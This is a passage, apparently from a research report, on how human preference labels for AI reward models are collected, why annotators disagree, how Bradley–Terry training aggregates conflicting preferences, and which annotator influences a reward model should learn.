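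The lowest figure was for whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4.

Some of this disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists compared responses instead of scoring each one. A psychiatrist who scores every response two points lower than a colleague still ranks the responses in the same order, but Jafari and colleagues' measure counts this difference in strictness as disagreement. Four models answered each prompt, so the researchers could use the existing scores to check how often the psychiatrists would prefer the same response.

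Experts can disagree widely in comparisons too. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), three programmers judged each of about 3,000 pairs of programs on a six-step scale. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in a feature such as the number of comments. Two programmers' answers differed by an average of 1.74 steps overall and 1.93 on pairs about comments. Random answers would differ by an average of 1.94. Hiring programmers therefore won't produce a shared standard for how many comments code should have.

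Averaging more experts' ratings gives a more reliable result if the experts' differences are mostly noise. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions, and the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five measures. By the formula in the section on position effects, averaging the ratings of eight to ten such experts would raise this to between 0.67 and 0.78.

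### Qualification tests and reference material

A qualification test shows only whether annotators have the skill it covers. To qualify for Mokhova and colleagues' study, programmers had to compare eight pairs of programs without a mistake, on questions such as which program had more comments or was more complex. Someone guessing would pass 0.4% of the time, but someone who gets each pair right 90% of the time would pass only 43% of the time, so requiring a perfect score excludes many capable people. Those who passed could see the difference between two programs, but they still disagreed about which was better.

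Developers who want annotators to catch errors should test them on realistic errors from the same field. A degree, which HelpSteer3-Preference required, is easier to verify but doesn't show that someone can find a mistake in a fluent answer.

Experts also need something to check answers against. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) evaluated AI advice for people whose partners spy on or harass them through phones and online accounts. Before judging an answer, two researchers agreed on relevant reference material, about three sources per question. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety. They had also helped write the scoring rules, so this agreement can't be credited to the sources alone. Still, shared sources avoid one problem in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, where people searching alone often found nothing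 to show that a wrong answer was wrong.

### Letting annotators skip

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its rules for contractors who evaluated Gemini's answers through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. They could previously skip questions that required expertise they lacked. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who is given a specialised cardiology question. Under the new rules, contractors had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they could skip a question only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Google responded that these workers do various tasks across its products and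 provide valuable feedback.

The new rule makes sense if annotators rate clarity and accuracy separately, since someone who knows no cardiology can still say that an answer is confusing. It is riskier when a single preference label covers everything.

Suppose 20% of annotators know the subject and spot an error 60% of the time, while the others spot it 10% of the time. As in the previous section, annotators who miss the error choose the wrong answer 70% of the time. If everyone has to answer, annotators choose the wrong answer in 56% of the labels. If those who don't know the subject skip, this falls to 28%, but the developers must offer each pair to five times as many people to get the same number of labels.

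Skipping also depends on annotators recognising what they don't know. Developers can test this by giving them pairs with known errors, some of which they may skip and some of which they must answer. If annotators are no more accurate on the pairs they choose to answer than on the ones they must answer, they aren't using the option to skip what they can't judge. Developers who don't allow skipping should at least save each annotator's note about missing expertise, so that they can exclude those labels later.

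### Fewer expert labels or more ordinary ones

If one expert label costs as much as five labels from other annotators, the better purchase depends on the kind of mistake. The table gives the chance of picking the better answer in two invented cases. In the second, experts spot the error 60% of the time and other annotators 20%.

| Kind of pair | One expert | One non-expert | Majority of five non-experts |
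|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can judge it, with some random error | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| The wrong answer reads better | 72% | 44% | 39% |

Five non-expert labels are better than one expert label when the non-experts' mistakes are random, but worse when most of them make the same mistake. Developers can compare experts and non-experts on a small sample from each subject, then pay for experts only where the non-experts' majority is often wrong.

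### Whether experts can judge for ordinary users

Experts may be poor judges of whether non-experts will find an answer clear or kind. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gives some support to this concern. Five physicians and ten laypeople evaluated the same medical answers. The ChatGPT answers that physicians scored higher for accuracy and completeness tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Among Gemini's answers, laypeople tended to trust the more accurate ones more. Both patterns are uncertain because so few people took part.

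The researchers who studied technology-facilitated abuse thought experts couldn't judge whether a person could act on the advice. They instead asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel following an answer and how difficult it would be. One said it would be hard to get a separate phone plan because their spouse paid the bills. Survivors commented 71 times that an answer was too long or overwhelming.

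But the survivors' ratings couldn't replace the expert review. The experts found a problem with accuracy, completeness or safety in 86% of the answers they checked, and survivors did not rate the flawless answers significantly higher than the others. Only 22 answers were flawless, so the study could have missed a difference. Survivors also rated how usable the advice was, not whether it was correct. Most still felt at least somewhat confident about following it.

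Developers can therefore ask experts about accuracy and safety, and ask the intended users about clarity and tone. They can also test whether experts are good judges of clarity. In such a test, users read either a plain or a technical version of the same correct answer and then answer questions about it, while experts choose the version they think is clearer. If users get 80% of the questions right after the plain version and 60% after the technical one, but experts prefer the technical version, the developers shouldn't use the experts' labels to judge clarity.

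## Interpreting disagreement between annotators

Experts and ordinary users can disagree about a response without either group making a mistake, and so can two annotators with the same training. A developer needs to know why annotators disagreed before deciding what a reward model should learn from the disagreement, and the vote count doesn't show this.

### Three ways to get a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of the labels for a pair favour response A, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A a margin of 0.41. Annotators may hardly care which response they get, or 60% may firmly want A while 40% firmly want B. In the first case, an assistant can give either response without disappointing anyone, but in the second, an assistant trained to give A will give 40% of people an answer they reject.

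Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that forced choices from anonymous annotators can't separate these cases, however many labels developers collect. Developers can separate them by showing the same annotator a pair twice and by letting annotators call a tie. All three situations in this table produce a 60–40 split when annotators have to choose:

| Situation | Ties, if allowed | Two annotators agree | An annotator repeats their choice |
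|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is usually indifferent and occasionally prefers A | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Everyone always sees a winner, but picks A only 60% of the time | 0% | 52% | 52% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 0% | 52% | 100% |

The last two columns refer to forced choices. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between them measures firm disagreement:

$$\text{firm disagreement} = P(\text{two annotators differ}) - P(\text{one annotator differs from themselves})$$

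This difference is 48 − 0 = 48 percentage points with two firm groups, and 48 − 48 = 0 in the other two situations. Real data usually fall in between. The students in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment agreed with themselves much more than with one another, so at least some of their disagreement was firm.

The proof assumes that indifferent annotators choose at random and that annotators judge a repeated pair afresh, so the earlier precautions for repeat tests apply here. A tie can mean that an annotator finds the responses equally good or can't judge them.

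A few repeats are enough to identify two groups of annotators with firm, opposing preferences. If annotators repeated their choices only 52% of the time, five repeats in a row would all match just 4% of the time. But if a fifth of annotators always choose A and the rest choose at random, the repeat rate is 60%, and distinguishing that from 52% takes about 300 repeats. Averaging over many response pairs of the same kind is therefore more practical.

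### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgements behind MultiPref and another dataset, HelpSteer2, and looked for the causes of disagreement. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred that each annotator preferred the response they scored higher. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

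The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to a pair. Their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
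| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

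One prompt asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command line. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request. Another user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether the 356-word or the 53-word answer was better.

Style and unclear tasks came up far more often than errors. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2025, the researchers conclude that such factors cause most disagreements, which challenges the usual practice of treating disagreement as noise.

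The table is better evidence of how the responses differed than of why annotators chose differently. The researchers collected no new judgements, so they couldn't check whether anyone would repeat a choice. Random error also produces many splits. Four annotators who each have an 80% chance of choosing the better response will all agree on only 41% of pairs. Most pairs differ in length, so a reader could easily mistake length for the cause of a random split. The error figures may also be too low, because the researchers could have missed some errors.

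Comparisons between groups need the same caution. Jha looked at 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. But if all four annotators had the same 80% chance of choosing the better response, luck alone would produce opposite winners in 11% of such pairs, so the 9.2% doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

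### Whether a reward model notices the split

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on every annotator's choice can in principle learn to score two responses close together when annotators are divided between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens by training reward models on either the majority choice for each pair or every annotator's choice. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

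| Pairs in the test set | MultiPref, majority verdicts | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority verdicts | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators preferred different responses | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |

Training on all the labels made the MultiPref model less confident about everything, but it remained about as confident on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed on. In HelpSteer2, the gap between the two was only four points. One likely reason is that responses that divide people often differ in an obvious way, such as one being seven times as long as the other. A model that gives each response a single score may turn any obvious difference into a wide margin between the scores.

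### Differences by person, country and topic

Researchers on three large projects asked a wide range of people what they want from an assistant. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most agreed that an assistant should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether it should reflect their values, and the average importance score for that was 54.

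The ranking of the 21 models in PRISM depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. One model fell four places among participants in the United States, another fell seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some models did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations without a set theme. Even the most popular model among US participants would be the favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

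Some of this variation is chance, since the researchers found that rankings based on 100 people were noisy. Participants also wrote their own prompts, and older people asked about elections and travel more often than younger people did. A difference between age groups could therefore come from their questions. However, preferences still differed among people who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

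*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. People aged 55 and over called a tie in 12.5% of comparisons and people under 35 in 9.7%, so requiring annotators to pick a winner may hide slightly more indifference among older annotators.

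Annotators' preferences seem to vary more within countries than between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose from four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers wrote most sets of responses to differ on one of two dimensions from international surveys of values: traditional and religious values versus secular ones, and an emphasis on security versus an emphasis on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but differed little between countries on these two dimensions.

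Part of the spread within countries may be random. Each person's position on a dimension is an average over only about seven prompts, so even people who chose at random would have different averages. Comparing each person's position on half of the prompts with their position on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

Preference datasets can also miss such differences. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave 21 models the same prompts, the English responses leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values. Only 15% of sets of four responses from one model included a traditional one, so annotators who wanted one usually couldn't choose it. The researchers' method for building the Community Alignment dataset, which asks the model for diverse responses, raised the figure to 60%. More than 2,500 of the dataset's prompts have labels from at least ten annotators,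 so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

### Why personal data added so little

If people's preferences differ, an assistant trained on one person's choices should suit that person better. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inviting 530 PRISM participants back about two years later. Each talked to four versions of an assistant based on Meta's Llama models, without knowing which was which. One version was unmodified, and another received a written description of the participant. A third was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. The fourth had the same training but also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's own ratings.

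| Version | Favourite after one response | Rating relative to the unmodified version (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Also trained on the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled ratings alone produced about three quarters of the improvement. The person's own ratings added a statistically significant 1.5 points, but after a full conversation, participants ranked neither trained version first significantly more often than the other. The descriptions seem to have hurt mainly because they shortened responses. Length also explained much of the benefit of pooled training, though the personal version kept a significant advantage after the researchers controlled for length.

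The participants' wishes seemed stable, since 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for an ideal AI in 2023 still reflected their preferences. This is weak evidence about their choices, because people may readily endorse their own words and because stated priorities barely predicted ratings in PRISM.

Even so, stable differences between people are compatible with weak personal prediction. Suppose half of all people choose the longer response 70% of the time and the other half choose the shorter one 70% of the time, and that they keep these tastes for years. Suppose also that length matters in only a quarter of pairs, and that on the rest everyone has the same preference, which they follow 70% of the time. The table shows how often a model would predict a person's choice:

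| What the model knows | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Only the pooled preferences | 65% |
| Three of the person's choices about length | 68% |
| The person's taste in length for certain | 70% |

Knowing everyone's taste perfectly would add only five points, because most pairs don't involve taste and people don't always choose according to it. Taste inferred from three of a person's choices is correct 78% of the time, which would add about three of those five points.

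PRISM had similar limits. The median participant made only 19 comparisons, and the models were instructed to answer in under 50 words, so the ratings contained little information about who wants long answers. People's choices were also noisy. When PRISM-X participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods gave the same favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o, given a participant's profile and the same conversations, picked the favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

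These results show that one method gained little from a small amount of personal data. A method with hundreds of comparisons per person, on pairs chosen to reveal how people differ, might do better. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends relying on people's observed choices rather than on labels such as age or nationality, partly because choices can also show that two groups want the same thing.

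### How ordinary training combines opposing groups

The input to most reward models doesn't identify the annotator who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the model's input. Besides the annotator's identity, examples include their instructions and mood.

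They proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by how often each one beats the others on average. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The result follows from the training loss. With unlimited data, and every pair compared equally often, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins match its actual wins:

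$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_b P(a \text{ over } b)$$

Here *a* is one response and *b* is each of the others in turn. The left side increases with *r*<sub>a</sub>, so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score.

This can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Score |
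|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Most annotators prefer response A to response B, but B scores 0.31 higher because everyone prefers it to response C. Without C in the data, A would lead by 0.41. Scoring B highest can be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but this result depends on which other responses the developers included.

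It also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so the theorem applies to them only loosely, through what the reward model learns from similar responses to other prompts.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 10, including the information helps by 1.2 points on average. But it loses 80% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on those comparisons scores it 1.39 lower than leaving it out. Siththaranjan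 and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts an average, μ, and a spread, σ, and the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

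where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. A 60% preference could come from a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or from a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. One pair can't distinguish these, so the model has to learn from others. A response with a wide spread will sometimes beat much stronger rivals and lose to much weaker ones.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had instructions to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The proportion of variation in scores that the text could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The model therefore detected the conflict without information about which instructions applied to each label.

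Scoring responses near the bottom of their range can also make a reward model less likely to favor harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Another version of the new method did so 32% of the time with its average scores, but only 13% with a score near the bottom of each response's range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68%.

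Disagreement between annotators with the same instructions is harder to detect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a model could pick out the divided pair when given one divided and one agreed pair, where guessing would score 50%:

| Reward model, trained on all labels | Finds the divided pair (MultiPref) | Finds the divided pair (HelpSteer2) | Predicts annotators' choices (MultiPref) | Predicts annotators' choices (HelpSteer2) |
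|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 44% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' average and spread | 55% | 57% | 53% | 57% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues' average and spread | 62% | 58% | 66% | 68% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' version also learned from ties and from whether each preference was slight or strong, which probably helped. A score of 62% is too low to classify individual pairs, but it can help developers decide which ones to examine first. The researchers also used a related model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. They read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive and found that 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing and 8 had an unclear task.

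A wide range can come from carelessness as well as from opposing values, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as hidden context too. Developers still need to go back to the annotators to find out what caused a disagreement.

### Sorting disagreement into its causes

The following procedure separates unclear instructions, errors, taste and values. It needs labels that identify each annotator, at least by a code.

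1. Choose a random sample of pairs on which annotators split, and have new annotators judge them. Some of the original splits were chance, so the new group will agree more often even if nothing has changed. Its disagreement rate is the baseline.
2. Give another group the same pairs with clearer prompts and guidelines. For the PostgreSQL request, the prompt could specify that the assistant should print only what a terminal would display.
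3. Give a third group the clearer version with a note on any factual errors, which an expert has checked.
4. Show the third group the same version again after a week or two, with the responses in the opposite order.

Here are some invented results:

| Comparison | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, ordinary task | 46% |
| Two annotators, clearer task | 38% |
| Two annotators, clearer task and errors pointed out | 30% |
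| One annotator, first and second showing of that version | 18% |

Of the original 46 points of disagreement, unclear instructions account for 8, unnoticed errors for another 8, and annotators' own inconsistency for 18. The remaining 12 are firm disagreement between people who understood the task and knew about the errors. Detecting either 8-point drop takes roughly 600 independent pairs of judgements per version. The order of the steps can affect the shares, because an error may matter only under one reading of the prompt.

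The clearer prompt should explain the user's goal, not the style they want. Adding "answer in two sentences" to the necklace question would end the disagreement about length, but only because annotators would judge length by the instruction instead of their own tastes.

Developers can separate taste from values by asking annotators who repeated their choice whether they would mind the assistant giving the other response to someone else. An annotator who prefers the short answer to the necklace prompt probably wouldn't mind. Another MultiPref prompt was a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response listed some, and the other rejected the idea. An annotator who objects to anyone receiving the list is expressing a value.

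Written reasons can suggest what to test, but annotators sometimes give reasons that didn't cause their choice. Developers can check a reason with edited pairs. If an annotator says the pet answer was too long, developers can show them two answers of equal length that take opposite positions, then two that take the same position at different lengths. If the annotator consistently chooses by position and shows no preference for length, the disagreement was about values, despite the reason they gave.

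Running all of this on every pair would cost too much. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) used a cheaper question that could help select pairs. Annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, so someone who liked A could still predict that most people would choose B. An ordinary reward model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, but at 0.57 when it had several. Only three annotators judged the 150 pairs, and a prediction about other people can be wrong. So an even split in the estimates is a reason to test a pair, but near-unanimity doesn't rule out an error that everyone missed.

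## Deciding which influences a reward model should reproduce

Once developers know what caused a set of preference labels, they still have to decide which of those causes the reward model should learn. If annotators prefer warm answers, warmth may be part of what makes an answer good, or it may distract them from the content. Experiments can measure the preference, but developers need a standard for judging whether it is a mistake.

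### Why choices alone can't identify a mistake

Suppose edited pairs show that length by itself makes annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time, a margin of 0.41. At least three accounts fit the labels equally well:

| What extra length is worth to annotators | What a bias towards length adds | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

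Annotators may want short answers but keep choosing long ones, perhaps because they take length as a sign of effort. More labels would give a more precise estimate of length's total effect on their choices, but would not show how much of that effect comes from each possible cause.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, *p*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

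$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants is enough to prove this. Watching the person for longer doesn't help identify their reward function, because the result holds even if the observer knows how the person would act in every situation.

Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. These accounts turn out to be about as simple as any that fit:

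- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do at each moment, and always fails.

An account of an annotator's choices combines what the annotator wants with a planner that turns those wants into choices. Reversing both parts of any sensible account gives another that predicts the same behaviour and needs a program of nearly the same length. Preferring the simpler account therefore can't distinguish an annotator who wants true answers and usually picks them from one who wants false answers and usually fails to get them.

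The proof assumes a computer language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the three above. One of their arguments is that human biases are full of detail. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. This may narrow the possible explanations of an annotator's choices more than assuming simplicity does. If an annotator prefers a long response with an error near the end, it is more plausible that they skimmed the end to save effort and missed the error than that they wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related assumption, that biases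 made sense in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that human goals differ from what evolution selected for.

Either way, the assumption comes from outside the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, and they don't think needing one makes the problem hopeless. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, so they must already share such assumptions.

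Researchers also have to make assumptions about which choices to trust when they interpret experiments. When annotators change their choice after a note points out an error, the researcher has only observed another choice. To treat the change as evidence that the first choice was a mistake, the researcher has to assume that a choice made knowing about the error is a better guide than one made without knowing. Few people would dispute that assumption, but others are more controversial, so developers should state which ones they use.

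### Four tests

Developers can put four questions to each influence:

1. The user test: does the influence exist for the person who will eventually use the assistant?
2. The facts test: would the annotator reverse the choice if told the relevant facts?
3. The reflection test: would the annotator endorse the influence after thinking about it?
4. The entitlement test: does the influence express a difference in taste or values that people are entitled to?

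### The user test

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) looks for a way to judge what is good for people whose choices change with circumstances. It separates the features of the options from the conditions of choosing, such as the time of day or how a seller presents the options. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that someone else makes the choice. Someone who has to give a buyer either a red car or a green one has reason to ask which colour the buyer would pick, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. The order in which a salesperson would have shown the buyer the cars no longer matters, because the buyer isn't the one choosing.

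A reward model is used to choose responses on the user's behalf, so it should reproduce only the influences that also apply to the user. It should not reproduce the effects of a response's position on the annotator's screen or the annotator's tiredness after 100 pairs. It should still account for length and tone, because the user has to read the response too.

This test is attractive because developers can usually apply it without deciding what people ought to want. However, the answer depends on the product. Someone reading a chat window sees headings, but someone listening to a voice assistant doesn't. Annotators may also work under conditions similar to those users experience. Users in a hurry may want short answers, but a hurried annotator's labels aren't necessarily a good record of what those users want, because the annotator may also have missed errors.

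Passing the test isn't enough to justify reproducing an influence, since a convincing false answer can fool users as well as annotators. Labels can also leave out things that matter to users, because a user may act on advice that the annotator only compared with an alternative.

Once developers have identified a condition of choosing, they must decide what to do when choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious basic rule ranks option *x* above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the conditions. Annotators' choices are too noisy to meet that standard, but a looser version would require a response to win most comparisons in both positions. Suppose response A wins 70% of comparisons when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The looser rule gives no ranking, while the Bradley–Terry model with a position term puts A ahead by 0.32 log-odds.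 To use that estimate, developers have to assume that coming first helps both responses equally.

### The facts test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonist theories hold that pleasure is what makes a life go well, and desire theories hold that getting what one wants is. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

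Preference labels fit most naturally with desire theories, but a desire can rest on a false belief. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to count the desires a person would have if they knew the relevant facts.

Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice as suspect if the person misunderstood the options, and as a mistake if the person's choices under better conditions contradict it. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out in front of a car doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit. The choices they make when they do watch the traffic are a better guide to what they want.

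Even critics of this approach accept it in some cases. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the uncontroversial example of a household that pays more than it needs to for the same energy because the tariffs are complicated. Price ranks the tariffs objectively, whatever the buyer's taste. Accuracy does the same for two answers that are identical except that one gives a wrong date.

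Some influences are harder to judge. In a 1990 experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and then asked whether they would sell it valued it at $7.12. No missing fact would show which price was wrong, although the difference looks irrational. Similarly, if annotators prefer a warm answer under one wording of the question and a plain answer under another, there may be no fact that would show which preference is wrong.

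Developers can also influence which response annotators prefer by choosing which facts to tell them. Saying that the longer answer takes an extra minute to read could favor the shorter one, while saying that it covers three extra points could favor the longer one, and both facts may be true. Facts that resolve a question about a response's content, such as whether a claim is false, are harder to use this way than facts that draw attention to a drawback or a benefit.

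The test needs a control group because annotators often change their choices when they see a pair again, even without new information. Suppose 200 annotators choose a wrong answer. Half see the pair again with a note about the error, and 75 of those 100 switch. The other half see it again without the note, and 25 switch. The note accounts for about 50 of the 75 switches. The 25 who saw the note and kept the wrong answer may want something other than accuracy, or may not believe the note.

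Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because people's values can change without their learning anything. Someone who takes up an art form may come to love its difficult works, though neither their old taste nor their new one is better informed. This matters more when an assistant helps someone for years than when an annotator makes a single comparison.

### The reflection test

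Some influences persist even when people are fully informed. A user may know that a reply is flattering and enjoy it anyway. Desire theorists have a similar problem with addiction. An addict with a steady supply of a drug satisfies many more desires than someone who never started, but the addict's life doesn't seem better. One response, which the Happier Lives Institute also describes, is to give priority to people's desires about their own desires. For example, an addict may want the drug but wish they didn't.

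To decide whether a reward model should reproduce a pattern in annotators' choices, researchers can show annotators the pattern and ask whether an assistant should follow it. Many people would defend a preference for clear headings, but hardly anyone would defend one for the left side of the screen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought.

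Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice about choices is just another choice, also made under particular conditions. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and they picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. If asked which choice they endorse, they would favour the healthy snack after lunch but might favour the unhealthy one in the late afternoon, and asking which of those two answers they endorse would raise the same problem again.

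Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about their own values also change with the order of the questions. They mention a 1974 study in which researchers argued with participants about which of several gambles it was rational to prefer, and some participants changed their minds. Those participants may have seen a mistake or given in to an argument.

Developers can vary the wording of the question to check how much the answers depend on it. Suppose 70% of annotators endorse their preference when asked about "more detailed" responses, but only 40% do when asked about "wordier" ones. Their reflection then hasn't settled whether the reward model should reproduce the preference. If 95% reject an influence under both wordings, developers can be confident in removing it.

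### The entitlement test

Infante and colleagues contrast a mistaken shopper with a two-year-old who wants more chocolate. The parent may be right to refuse, but the child isn't making a mistake, because the chocolate really is pleasant. Many differences between annotators aren't mistakes either, such as preferring a blunt answer to a gentle one.

Developers can respect such a taste without imposing it on every user. If 60% of annotators prefer gentle answers, the other 40% are just as entitled to blunt ones. The reward model should take account of the user or the context when developers have that information. Otherwise, it should treat the majority's taste as a default that users can change.

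This test is also the only one of the four that deals directly with people outside the conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, and may be right about their own enjoyment, but the copyright holders have a claim too. Likewise, if most annotators don't notice a certain form of discrimination, averaging their judgements of harm will produce a model that discriminates in that way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected.

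The main objection is that no experiment can establish what people are entitled to. Developers could use the test to keep the values they share and call the rest illegitimate. They can reduce this risk by letting outsiders help write the rules and by publishing the rules before looking at the labels. Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances, so people who have always been treated poorly may say they are satisfied.

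### Whether there is a true preference to recover

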